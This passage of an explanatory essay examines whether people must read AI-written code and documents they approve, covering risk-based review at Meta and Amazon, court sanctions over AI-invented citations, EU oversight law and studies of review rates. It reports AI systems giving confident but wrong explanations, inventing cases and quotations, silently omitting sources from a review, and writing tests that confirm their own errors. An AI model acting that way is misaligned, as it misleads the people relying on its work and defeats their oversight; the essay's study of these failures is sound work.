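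Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks that calling the port easy because there was an original to copy undersells it. He thinks AI can build and refine very complex software if people can build a system to verify it and give proper direction. That condition is hard to meet for new software, because somebody has to work out what correct behaviour would be before a system can check for it.

### An agent can explain or rewrite the code

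Antirez recommends asking an agent how a part of the design works and then judging whether the design is right, instead of reading the code. He thinks this is much faster than reading line by line and better focused, because AI models write good individual functions but are weaker on large ideas. He wants programmers to control the ideas in their software and would rather spend his reviewing time on testing and on a plain-language description of the design.

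This view is closer to Storey's position than it sounds. A programmer who really understands the design may have very little comprehension debt, whether or not she has read the code. The two positions differ mainly on whether she can gain that understanding by asking questions.

The difficulty is knowing whether the answers are true. Willison (2026) quotes Florian Herrengt describing two colleagues chasing a bug their team has already tried to fix three times. One asks where the data comes from, and the other has to ask Claude. They watch a long, confident answer appear, and neither can tell whether any of it is right.

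Something similar happened to a programmer at Trail of Bits who wrote Vendetect, a tool that detects copied code. It crashed for one user, who asked Claude why. Claude blamed a complicated function and submitted a detailed explanation and a rewrite. The programmer had written that function himself some months earlier, and still found the explanation plausible. The rewrite stopped the crash, but Vendetect no longer produced any output. The real cause was that the user had two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which his Mac treated as the same.

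This story gives some support to the view that people need not read the code. The programmer didn't have to read the rewrite to reject it, because the output was empty and the tests failed. He then found the real cause by going back to the old code and making it crash again. A team can often test an explanation this way, by working out what should happen if it is true and checking whether it does. The story also dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, although that alone doesn't establish how well agents now repair code that their users don't understand.

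If the explanations fail, the team can have the code rewritten. After the Bun port, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto said in a comment quoted by Willison that Bun could now switch to almost any language in a week or two, which made Rust "expendable". But Bun could treat its code as expendable only because it had thorough tests and a working program to copy. The shop has a few tests, none of which covers customer 13, and its unread code is the only complete record of how its order history behaves.

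## The view that people should read only what matters most

A team that can't read everything its agents write can read the changes in which a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and leave the rest to tests and other automatic checks. This idea came up at a retreat for senior software engineers in Utah in February 2026. In Thoughtworks' *Reflections on the Future of Software Engineering Retreat*, Rachel Laycock writes that teams might skip review where code quality matters less and concentrate on the areas where it really matters. A few people she met there were already sorting their code by risk.

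The retreat's report, *The future of software engineering* (2026), distinguishes internal tools, services that outsiders use, and safety-critical systems. One participant wanted organisations to ask "what is the blast radius if this code is wrong", meaning how much damage it could do, instead of whether somebody had reviewed it, and then to check the code in proportion to that risk. In *Fragments* (2026), Fowler, who convened the retreat, quotes a line that calls this sorting "the new core engineering discipline".

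*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that a team that insists on reading every line can ship only as much as its people can read. Storey would presumably reply that this limit is healthy, because it stops the code from growing faster than the team can keep up with. Meta hasn't kept to this limit. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code per change there roughly doubled in a year and that each developer made 51 per cent more changes, mostly because of agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

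### Rules for choosing what to read

One rule is to choose what to read by how much other code depends on it. In Anthropic's 2025 talk *Vibe coding in prod*, Erik Schluntz, a researcher at the company, advised programmers to confine vibe coding to "leaf nodes", the parts of a program that nothing else relies on, and to keep a deep understanding of the core. He thinks people can check most qualities of software from outside, much as a chief executive can spot-check an accountant's figures, but he knows of no good way to detect technical debt without reading the code. Technical debt does little harm in a leaf node because nobody is likely to build on it.

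Schluntz described how his colleagues used Claude to make a 22,000-line change to code that trains AI models. Most of the change was in leaf nodes. They spent days working out the requirements and guiding Claude, and they reviewed the parts they expected to extend later. They also ran long stress tests and designed the system so that they could easily check its inputs and outputs.

The shop's order history is also a leaf node. Nothing else in the app relies on it, so the rule would let the team leave it unread, even though it might show customer 12 the orders of customer 13. When someone in the audience asked about security, Schluntz said that people have to know enough about the context to recognise what is dangerous, and that Anthropic's change ran entirely offline. His rule limits the harm from technical debt, but a team needs another rule for security. A leaf node can also stop being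 one when new code is built on it. If the shop builds its list of returned goods on the order history, that list will depend on code that nobody has read.

Another rule is to choose which code to read by what it affects. One article in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues singles out authentication (checking that users are who they claim to be), payments, data deletion and database migrations (moving stored data into a new structure). Deletion and migration are probably on the list because a team can often restore an earlier version of its code in minutes but may not be able to restore its data.

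A team that sorts changes by reversibility should therefore ask whether it can undo a change's effects, not just the change itself. The shop can withdraw its order history quickly, but customer 12 will still have seen what customer 13 bought.

Some rules depend on who will use the software or how long it will last. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) describes a traffic-light scheme discussed at a second retreat, held in Switzerland in June. Green covers software for personal use; amber covers software for a team and requires its members to have training; red covers software for the whole company and requires professional engineers. Other programmers would accept a shallower understanding of a prototype they plan to throw away.

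Meta's RADAR system combines several rules to decide whether a change can join the main code without a person reviewing it first. It always sends some code to people, including open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on company accounts. Agents at Meta do routine jobs from standard sets of instructions, and if changes made from one set have caused an incident in the past 60 days, people must review later changes made from that set. A model then scores each remaining change by how likely it is to cause an incident. Finally, an AI reviewer checks the code for problems such as logic errors and security holes. A change must pass every step to skip human review. If an agent wrote it, people also get some time to reject it before it goes in.

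Thoughtworks suggests a rule that needs no estimate of risk. Engineers set limits in advance on what agents may do, and a person steps in whenever a change breaks one.

### Choosing 40 changes out of 100

Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week and has time to read 40. Ten are risky, meaning a mistake in them would do serious harm. If the team picks 40 changes at random, it will read 4 of the risky ones on average and leave 6 unread. Now suppose a sorting step flags 8 of the 10 risky changes and no more than 32 harmless ones. The team can read every flagged change without exceeding 40, which leaves at most 2 risky changes unread.

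In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) at Amazon collected 2,980 past software changes at Prime Video, the company's streaming service, of which 149 had caused incidents. They trained a model on features of the code and the change. It caught 79 per cent of the harmful changes, and 93 per cent of the changes it flagged were harmful.

They also tried simply asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, which changes were risky. It caught almost as many, 78 per cent, but only 16 per cent of its warnings were right. It therefore flagged about a quarter of all changes. With the same error rates, it would flag about 28 of the 100 changes in the example, and the team could still read that many. A sorter that gives many false alarms can still be useful if people have time to check them.

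The size of a change was a poor guide to whether it was harmful. Using only measures of size, such as the number of lines added, the trained model caught 61 per cent of the harmful changes, and nearly half its warnings were wrong. It did much better using only measures of the code itself, such as structural complexity. A team that reads long changes and approves short ones unread may therefore be choosing badly. These figures are rough, though, because there were only 149 harmful changes.

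At one setting, Meta's risk score flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. If a team in the example chose equally well, it would read 10 changes and leave 4 risky ones unread, which is better than reading 40 at random.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into the main code. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and programmers later reversed them at one-third the rate. Adams and colleagues didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and the system accepts only changes that already look safe, so the figures can't show whether human reviewers would have prevented more incidents. But they suggest that a sorter can pick out many changes that rarely cause trouble, which is most of what the middle view requires.

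The example also assumes that anyone who reads a risky change will notice what is wrong with it. According to Thoughtworks, nobody in the room at the June retreat could cite data on how many defects manual review catches. Suppose all 10 risky changes contain a mistake and readers notice half the mistakes in the changes they read. The team would then catch 2 mistakes by reading at random and 4 by using the sorter, so 6 would get through even with sorting.

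If the sorter flags only 28 changes, the team has time to read 12 more, which it could pick at random from the 72 that the sorter passed. It would then find a risky change that the sorter had missed about once every three weeks. That isn't often, but without such a sample the team might learn about the sorter's misses only from customers.

### When the sorter is wrong

The sorter has to judge a change before anyone has read it, and dangerous changes don't always look dangerous. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large, unnamed technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of pull requests a day. Many are routine, but a few cause severe incidents because of subtle interactions, incomplete checks or wrong settings. From a description alone, the shop's order history would look like a harmless page that displays a list.

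The risk is greater if the agent that wrote a change also rates it. An agent that left out the check on who is asking for the orders probably treated the feature as a simple display, and will rate it as one. Programmers at the February retreat had seen a similar problem with tests. An agent that gets the code wrong may also write a test that confirms the wrong behaviour, so these programmers have the tests written before the code.

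Suppose 5 of the 10 risky changes in the example contain a serious mistake. If the sorter's 2 misses are unrelated to where the mistakes are, 1 of those 5 changes goes unread on average. But if the agent tends to make serious mistakes in the changes whose risk it underrates, both missed changes may contain one. Then 2 of the 5 go unread, although the sorter still flags 8 of the 10 risky changes.

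Defenders of the middle view can reply that an agent doesn't have to rate its own work. Meta uses a separate scoring model, and its rules about open-source code and company accounts don't depend on anyone's estimate of risk. Its AI reviewer may miss some of the same problems as the agent that wrote the code, but a change must also pass the other steps. The shop could require a person to read any code that handles customers' orders, however low the agent rates the risk.

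They can also point out that the team was never going to read all 100 changes carefully. If it has time for 40, it will skim the rest or approve them unread, so the sorter only has to choose better than a tired reviewer would. This seems right, as long as the team doesn't treat an unflagged change as proven safe. Meta now relies on its score more than it used to. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes how the company uses the score to block risky changes during code freezes, when it restricts changes to avoid outages. A low score can now help a change go in with no human review, so missing a risky change matters more.

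Even a perfect sorter would do little to help a team understand the 60 changes it doesn't read. Defenders might say there is little to understand in a change that deletes unused code or corrects a comment. Adams and colleagues looked at how automated review affects the spread of knowledge at Meta and found the trade-off favourable so far, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those that people usually review. They warn that the trade-off may change as RADAR takes on more.

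### Explaining a change before approval

A reviewer can read all 40 chosen changes and still not understand them. Tavantzis and colleagues looked for what programmers recommend doing about this. They chose their 76 sources from 135 candidates, keeping those that were relevant and scored at least 5 out of 10 for qualities such as evidence and the author's expertise. They grouped individual statements from these sources into themes but did not report how many sources recommend each practice.

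They found that programmers try to prevent the debt in two ways. Some try to stay engaged with the work. They might sketch a solution before consulting the AI, or refuse to generate more code than they can review in one sitting. Others try to capture understanding in documents and automatic steps, for example by recording the reasons for a decision, limiting the size of pull requests or testing the code against a specification.

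Tavantzis and colleagues advise teams to use review to test understanding. The reviewer asks the author to explain her reasoning and assumptions. If she can't, the team should close that gap in understanding before merging rather than reject the change. One source describes setting up an agent to quiz programmers about its code and block the change until they can explain it.

At the shop, the reviewer could have asked how the code decides whose orders to show. The programmer wouldn't have known, and while finding out, she might well have discovered that the code never checks. Asking takes a few seconds and doesn't require reading any code.

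She could also put the question to the agent and repeat its answer. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents wanted evidence that a person had verified the code and would take responsibility for maintaining it, as well as passing tests and a plausible explanation. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) argues that contributors should supply evidence and make clear who owns the code before they take up a reviewer's time. A reviewer at the shop could ask the programmer to log in as customer 12, request customer 13's orders and show what happens, which would be harder to fake than an explanation. Tavantzis and colleagues say the practices they collected still need to be tested to see whether they work.

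Storey suggests that teams might require at least one person to understand each AI-generated change fully before it ships. If a team applied this to every change, it would have to give up the middle view, because people who have time to read 40 changes can hardly understand 100 in full. The team could instead apply the rule only to the changes its sorter flags, or it could make fewer changes. Even with the rule, the team could lose its understanding of a change if the only person who understands it resigns.

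Thoughtworks would rather have people build their understanding together while the code is being written. A senior engineer demonstrates how to think critically about the design while a junior engineer guides the work and an AI generates the code. One participant in the February retreat said that pair programming "solves all of this", because people who work in pairs are constantly trying to understand the code.

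However, reading a change in pairs takes as much working time in total as having an author and a reviewer each read it properly on their own. Pairing may well teach them more in that time, but a team with time to read only 40 changes would still have to choose which ones to work on in pairs.

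## The view that whoever signs a document answers for it

A lawyer who has time to check only 40 of the 100 cases in her brief can't file it and hope that the other 60 exist. She can cite fewer cases, ask for more time or get help, but if she signs the brief as it is, she answers for all 100. Courts care little about who or what wrote it. Outside the courts, the same view would let people use as much AI-written text as they like, as long as a named person checks each document and takes the consequences if it is wrong.

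### What a signer asserts

Long before AI could write a brief, American courts had settled that a lawyer who signs one answers for it. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a lawyer had signed several papers alleging forgery without properly investigating the claim, and the trial court fined his firm. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Rule 11, as it then stood, allowed a fine only against the person who signed. Justice Scalia wrote that a signer can't leave the checking to a trusted subordinate or a partner, because he represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment". Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that lawyers might take more care if their firms were liable too. A 1993 revision of the rule largely adopted his position on firms but kept the signer's own duty.

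In June 2025 the English High Court applied the same idea to AI in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). It held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they must answer for a trainee's work. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, had already warned them in January 2024 not to take a chatbot's output on trust. It added that misleading a court by accident would still count as "incompetent and grossly negligent".

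Rule 11 no longer expressly mentions reading, but some judges have in effect restored the requirement. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports a New York ruling that a lawyer who submits cases without reading them violates the rule. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a recent change to one state's court rules, under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

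This duty requires less than the understanding that Naur or Storey had in mind. A lawyer could confirm that all her cases exist and that she describes them accurately, and still not see why her argument fails. The lawyers who got into trouble hadn't made even those checks.

### Who signed, and what was false

The High Court's judgment also covers a claim for £89.4 million that Hamad Al-Haroun brought against Qatar National Bank. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, submitted a witness statement that cited cases which didn't exist. The judge became suspicious, and a court assistant checked 45 citations in the papers from both men. Eighteen of the cases were invented, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers, and many of the real ones didn't support the point they were cited for. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and Hussain had relied on it without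 checking. The High Court accepted that Hussain hadn't known the cases were fake, so it didn't start contempt proceedings, but it referred him to his regulator for a "lamentable failure" to check.

In *Flycatcher*, a New York trademark case that National Law Review describes, the defendant's lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist. When the court asked him to explain, his reply contained another false citation, and so did the next brief he proposed to file. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the case without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer personally to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She said that she didn't object to lawyers using AI, only to this lawyer's refusal to verify what he filed.

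Judges have signed false text too. In October 2025 two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, admitted that their staff had used AI to draft court orders. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who didn't appear in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that the judges withdrew the orders after the litigants pointed out the errors. Both judges told the Senate committee's chairman that the orders had been issued without their chambers' usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). Wingate now requires a second person to review every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. Neals has forbidden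 his clerks and interns to draft opinions with AI.

Outside the courts, the best-known case is a 237-page report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government about a computer system for imposing welfare penalties. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes how Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that he had never heard of and whose title was outside her field. The report also cited other works that didn't exist and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of AI, and refunded over A$97,000. That is about 22 per cent of the contract's original value, which CFO Dive put at roughly A$440,000 based on the government's procurement notices.

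Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect the report's findings. A barrister in *Ayinde*, the other case before the High Court, had similarly defended her fake citations by saying that the legal principles were sound and that other cases supported them. Her side compared the error to a wrong label on a tin that contains the right product. The judges replied that this "entirely misses the point". Readers take a reference to mean that somebody consulted a source and found support in it. If Deloitte's findings didn't depend on the false references, those references had only made the report look better researched than it was.

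### When a person must approve a machine's decision

Under European data protection law, an approval without a proper review may not count as human approval. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Software that refuses someone a loan could be making such a decision, and the bank can't avoid the rule just by having an employee click "Confirm". In guidelines finalized in 2018, European data protection regulators said that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely passes on the software's result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated.

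This is the clearest official answer to rubber-stamp approvals. A court may punish a lawyer for signing a brief he hasn't read, but the brief still has his signature on it. The regulators, by contrast, would treat the bank's decision as if no employee had taken part. However, Article 22 covers only decisions about individual people, so it would not apply to the code at the shop or Deloitte's report.

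Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

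A recruiter may understand automation bias and still accept the software's ranking of her two-hundredth applicant without opening the file. Article 14 is meant to ensure that she can overrule the software, but being able to overrule it doesn't guarantee that she has read enough to know when she should.

### Text that looks finished

Most office documents never reach a judge or a regulator, and nobody formally signs them. In September 2025 researchers from BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University published a survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States about "workslop", their term for AI-made work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Forty per cent said they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that each instance took up nearly two hours of their time on average. Based on these estimates and the employees' salaries,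 the researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each person affected.

These figures are rough because the recipients had to guess whether AI had made a document and how much time they had lost. Some probably blamed AI for a colleague's ordinary bad work. BetterUp also sells coaching to companies that might want to fix the problem. Still, the people who received workslop had much the same complaint as reviewers of AI-written code.

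*Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with one such repair. The researchers used AI to help them review research on how food systems change, a subject they knew well. They collected 280 papers. Two of the researchers chose the 31 most relevant, and Claude made its own list of 31, but only six papers were on both lists. Claude then used the same prompt to write a review from each list. The review based on its own list was mainstream and politically neutral, while the one based on the researchers' list was critical and concerned with power, though nobody had asked for either slant.

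Both reviews looked competent at first, but on closer reading the researchers found that the second had left out 11 of the 31 papers, with no note of the omission. Annabelle Gouttebroze, one of the researchers, spent eight hours finding the gaps and adding the missing papers, longer than it would normally take to draft a review from existing notes.

Another fault would have passed the kind of check that courts require. The review correctly reported a paper's finding that 81 per cent of the Dutch farms in a conservation scheme got less than a tenth of their income from it. The review used these figures to question whether farming could become sustainable through the market, but the paper had used them to argue that subsidies were essential to keep farmers in the scheme. A careful assistant could confirm that the paper exists and that both numbers are right, but only someone who had read the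 paper would notice that the review had used them to make a different point.

Some gaps won't show up even if a person reads every source on the list. Saadi Lahlou, the senior member of the team, knew of a theory that fitted their evidence well. He didn't mention it because he wanted to see whether it would come up in the process, and it didn't. Anyone who relied on the finished review would have had no reason to suspect that the theory was missing.

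Lahlou and colleagues conclude that people need to have read the literature to notice what is wrong with an AI's summary of it, but that they use AI largely to avoid that reading. This was a single qualitative study of one topic, and the four researchers judged reviews they had helped to make. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may be less likely to leave out papers they have been given. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the theory that the AI missed, because the human team had missed it too.

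Rudge caught the invented book because he knew Crawford's work. A civil servant who read all 237 pages carefully could easily have accepted it. A signer who doesn't know the subject has to check the sources as well as read the text.

### Does liability make people read?

Many more fake citations have come to light since *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over decisions that ChatGPT had invented. If the threat of punishment made lawyers check their briefs, fake citations should have become rarer. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI made up. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It held 1,455 by 17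 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data.

Many of these people had no professional duty, since 885 of the 1,492 American cases as of October involved people representing themselves. But cases involving lawyers also rose, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026. In February the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, complained that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training sessions and pleas from judges.

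The totals don't prove that punishment has failed. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers now write with AI, or how many fake citations lawyers caught because they feared a fine. Courts and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting fake citations. The database grew by about three cases a day between June and December 2025. Since then it has grown by about five a day, and the rate did not rise between May and October. If lawyers' use of AI kept rising over those months, the share of AI-assisted briefs that end up in the database may have fallen.

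Fines have usually been small. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among US cases involving lawyers that list a sum of money. Suppose a proper check takes four hours that a lawyer could bill at $300 each. Skipping it saves her $1,200, so she gains financially unless her chance of having to pay the $3,000 is above 40 per cent. She may be more afraid of ruining her reputation. National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes a federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience who resigned in March 2026 after filing an AI-drafted brief with invented quotations.

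Weak incentives don't explain a case in Illinois as easily. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that in December 2025 a court fined a firm of about 440 lawyers $50,000, and one lawyer another $10,000, over a brief that a partner had partly written with ChatGPT. The firm's policy required lawyers to review AI output meticulously. The partner had published an article on the dangers of unverified AI, and another court had already punished her for false citations. But she knew that other partners would review the brief, and they did. The lead lawyer said that checking the cases wasn't part of his final review. Each could assume that somebody else had checked them, much as the team at the shop could assume that its reviewer had read the code. Scalia's insistence on one personally responsible signer makes more sense given this risk, although it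 works only if the signer knows that he is supposed to do the checking.

If courts asked lawyers to promise explicitly that they had checked everything, lawyers could easily sign that promise unread too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes a ruling on Tricia Lindsay, a New York lawyer whose briefs cited invented cases. She swore that she typically checks case names and citations by hand against legal databases. The judge concluded that she obviously hadn't done so here, because any such check would have exposed the fakes immediately.

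Liability seems to change routines after something has gone wrong. The law centre in *Ayinde* had never checked the citations of the barristers it hired, and now it checks all of them. Wingate's staff now print out every case. The High Court apparently hopes to bring about such changes before something goes wrong, since it said that guidance alone was "insufficient" and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures. In future cases it may ask whether they took those measures.

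Liability affects who pays even when it doesn't make anyone read the document. A court can make a careless lawyer cover the costs of opponents who had to search for the invented cases he cited. This remedy is reasonable, and recipients of workslop have nothing like it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Willison quotes, wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He argues that if companies were liable for a human writer's errors but could blame the same errors on faulty AI, they would have a reason to replace their writers with AI.

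But the loss doesn't always fall on the person who could have prevented it. The client in *Flycatcher* lost a lawsuit because of briefs he had hired a lawyer to write. A signer may also have little chance to check the document. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports on a Delaware lawyer who received a brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors. The judge found he had broken the rules of professional conduct but fined only his two colleagues. If organisations give people far more to approve than they can check, signing mainly determines in advance who will be blamed.

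### Ignoring the writing

Some people think it is a mistake to ask anyone to vouch for long AI-written texts. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that polish no longer shows that anyone took care over a scientific paper, as Willison argued about software projects. He therefore thinks reviewers waste their attention by reading the text closely.

Kostakos proposes that researchers submit a 1,500-word brief with an appendix of any length. Reviewers would read only the brief and judge whether the project is worthwhile, whether the approach is convincing and whether the likely gains justify the effort. AI models would check the appendix by recalculating the statistics, rerunning the code and re-examining the data. The reviewers would see the resulting checklist, and a paper would have to pass both the human review and the AI check. Kostakos expects critics to say that this rewards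 a good sales pitch. He answers that repeating an analysis is a much stronger check than having a tired reviewer skim the methods section.

Kostakos is probably right about statistics and code, since a person who reads a results table rarely recalculates it. His proposal would also change what reviewers assert when they accept a paper, because they would vouch for its importance and leave AI to check its accuracy. He says that acceptance has never really meant that a paper is correct, but many readers surely take it that way. He also leaves open who would audit the models, and three rounds of AI review didn't save the lawyer in *Flycatcher*.

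Kostakos offers the proposal as a provocation, without data or references, and discloses that a language model drafted parts of the text. The proposal is weakest on the kind of work that Lahlou and colleagues studied. It would move the discussion of earlier research to the appendix, which no reviewer has to read. A model could confirm there that every cited paper exists, but it would also have to detect that the review had presented a paper about subsidies as an argument about markets, and that a theory nobody had mentioned was missing.

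## Do reviewers still read the code they approve?

Researchers can't watch thousands of reviewers at work, so they study records of who approved each pull request, when, and what they wrote. The approval at the shop would appear in such records as a silent approval, meaning one with no written comment. The fullest study of these records comes from a company whose management had asked for twice as many pull requests.

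### A company told to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, during which they opened 196,212 pull requests. The company, which the paper doesn't name, supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

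The researchers call the site unusually favourable to AI. The company paid for coding tools without limiting how many people used them or how heavily, and it encouraged experiments. It also had many new projects, where AI raised output by about 44 per cent. The gain in older projects was 12 per cent and statistically uncertain. They therefore treat the gain in output as an upper bound, not as what an average company should expect. The site was probably less favourable to careful review, because the target counted merged pull requests and reviewers who stopped to ask questions reduced that count.

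Developers took up the tools in different months, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. If everyone at the company opened 10 per cent more pull requests one month, only a rise beyond that 10 per cent would count as an effect of AI. By this method, a developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when she started using AI, and it had reached roughly one and a half times its old level by April 2026. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and some stricter versions of the comparison give a smaller one. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just cutting the same work into smaller pieces.

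The researchers couldn't use this method to explain the overall changes in review. They had only one company's totals over time, so they couldn't separate the effect of AI-written code from that of other changes in the same months, such as the arrival of AI reviewers. In those totals, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

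These are shares of a growing total. For every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, it handled 310 by April 2026. If the shares apply to those totals, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, but the number without one rose from 61 to 245, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention to give, and to have approved the extra work with just a click.

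Some of the missing reviews resulted from company policy. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, much as Meta does with RADAR. The company did not speed up the reviews in which people wrote comments. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times fell mainly because a smaller share of pull requests received human comments.

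Reviewers may still have had time to read everything, though. In April 2026 the average developer changed about 12,500 lines of code over 15 active days, or roughly 820 lines a day. At Thoughtworks' hypothetical speed, a colleague would need about 50 minutes to read a day's work, up from 22 minutes in early 2025. This assumes everyone shares the reviewing equally, and real reading could be much slower, particularly in unfamiliar code. Still, a company that wanted its code read could set aside 50 minutes a day for it.

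### Fewer readers, but no more reverts

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. It should have risen if the unread changes had been full of obvious faults. The researchers also checked what developers did in the week after merging a pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written. Developers opened a bug fix in the same project 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. They were busier in general, with little sign that the extra work was cleanup.

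People who think nobody needs to read code can fairly cite these results, but developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault. Nobody at the shop would revert the order history change until customer 12 saw a stranger's purchases. Bug fixes also grew faster than other kinds of work. The researchers estimate that by April 2026 AI use had multiplied a developer's bug fixes by 2.6, against 1.8 for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI code. They conclude only that they found no sudden drop in quality, so the long-term effect is still unknown.

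### Public projects on GitHub

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular public projects on GitHub, and found no recorded review on 61 per cent of them. Of the 12,975 with a review, AI alone had reviewed 59 per cent, people alone 10 per cent, and both together 31 per cent. (The paper's text gives 40 per cent for the last group, but the counts in its table make it 31.) Only 16 per cent of all the pull requests therefore had a recorded review by a person.

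The two studies count differently, so that result can't be compared directly with the company's 68 per cent, although it sounds far worse. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody approved it. By a similar rule, the company's figure would be about 21 per cent. Duma and colleagues also don't separate merged pull requests from rejected or ignored ones, and code that nobody merges adds nothing to a project's comprehension debt.

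The 61 per cent also reflects the projects more than any special neglect of AI-written code. In projects that received both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in 30.1 per cent of the agent-written ones and 30.8 per cent of the human-written ones. But among reviewed pull requests, people had worked without an AI reviewer on 25 per cent of the human-written ones and only 8 per cent of the agent-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written code were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check. Someone who gives that order may have read the code closely or may have seen only that the check failed.

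Later data from public projects are more reassuring. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,860 of these projects up to February 2026. (Agarwal also worked on the company study.) In mid-2025 the projects merged more than half of their agent-written pull requests without human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12 per cent, close to the steady 14 per cent for human-written ones. Human review of agents' work therefore became more common on GitHub during some of the months when human review shrank at the company. One possible reason is that a volunteer who runs a public project can let a stranger's pull request wait, whereas the company's reviewers worked beside colleagues with a target to meet.

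The public projects also seem to have chosen what to read, as the middle view recommends. Among projects that merged some work unreviewed, 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 41 per cent of their refactorings (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25 per cent of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the shares ranged only from 8 to 14 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects sorted agents' changes by perceived risk. Tests are an odd thing to leave unread, though, because a team that trusts unread code when it passes the tests needs somebody to have checked that they test for the right things.

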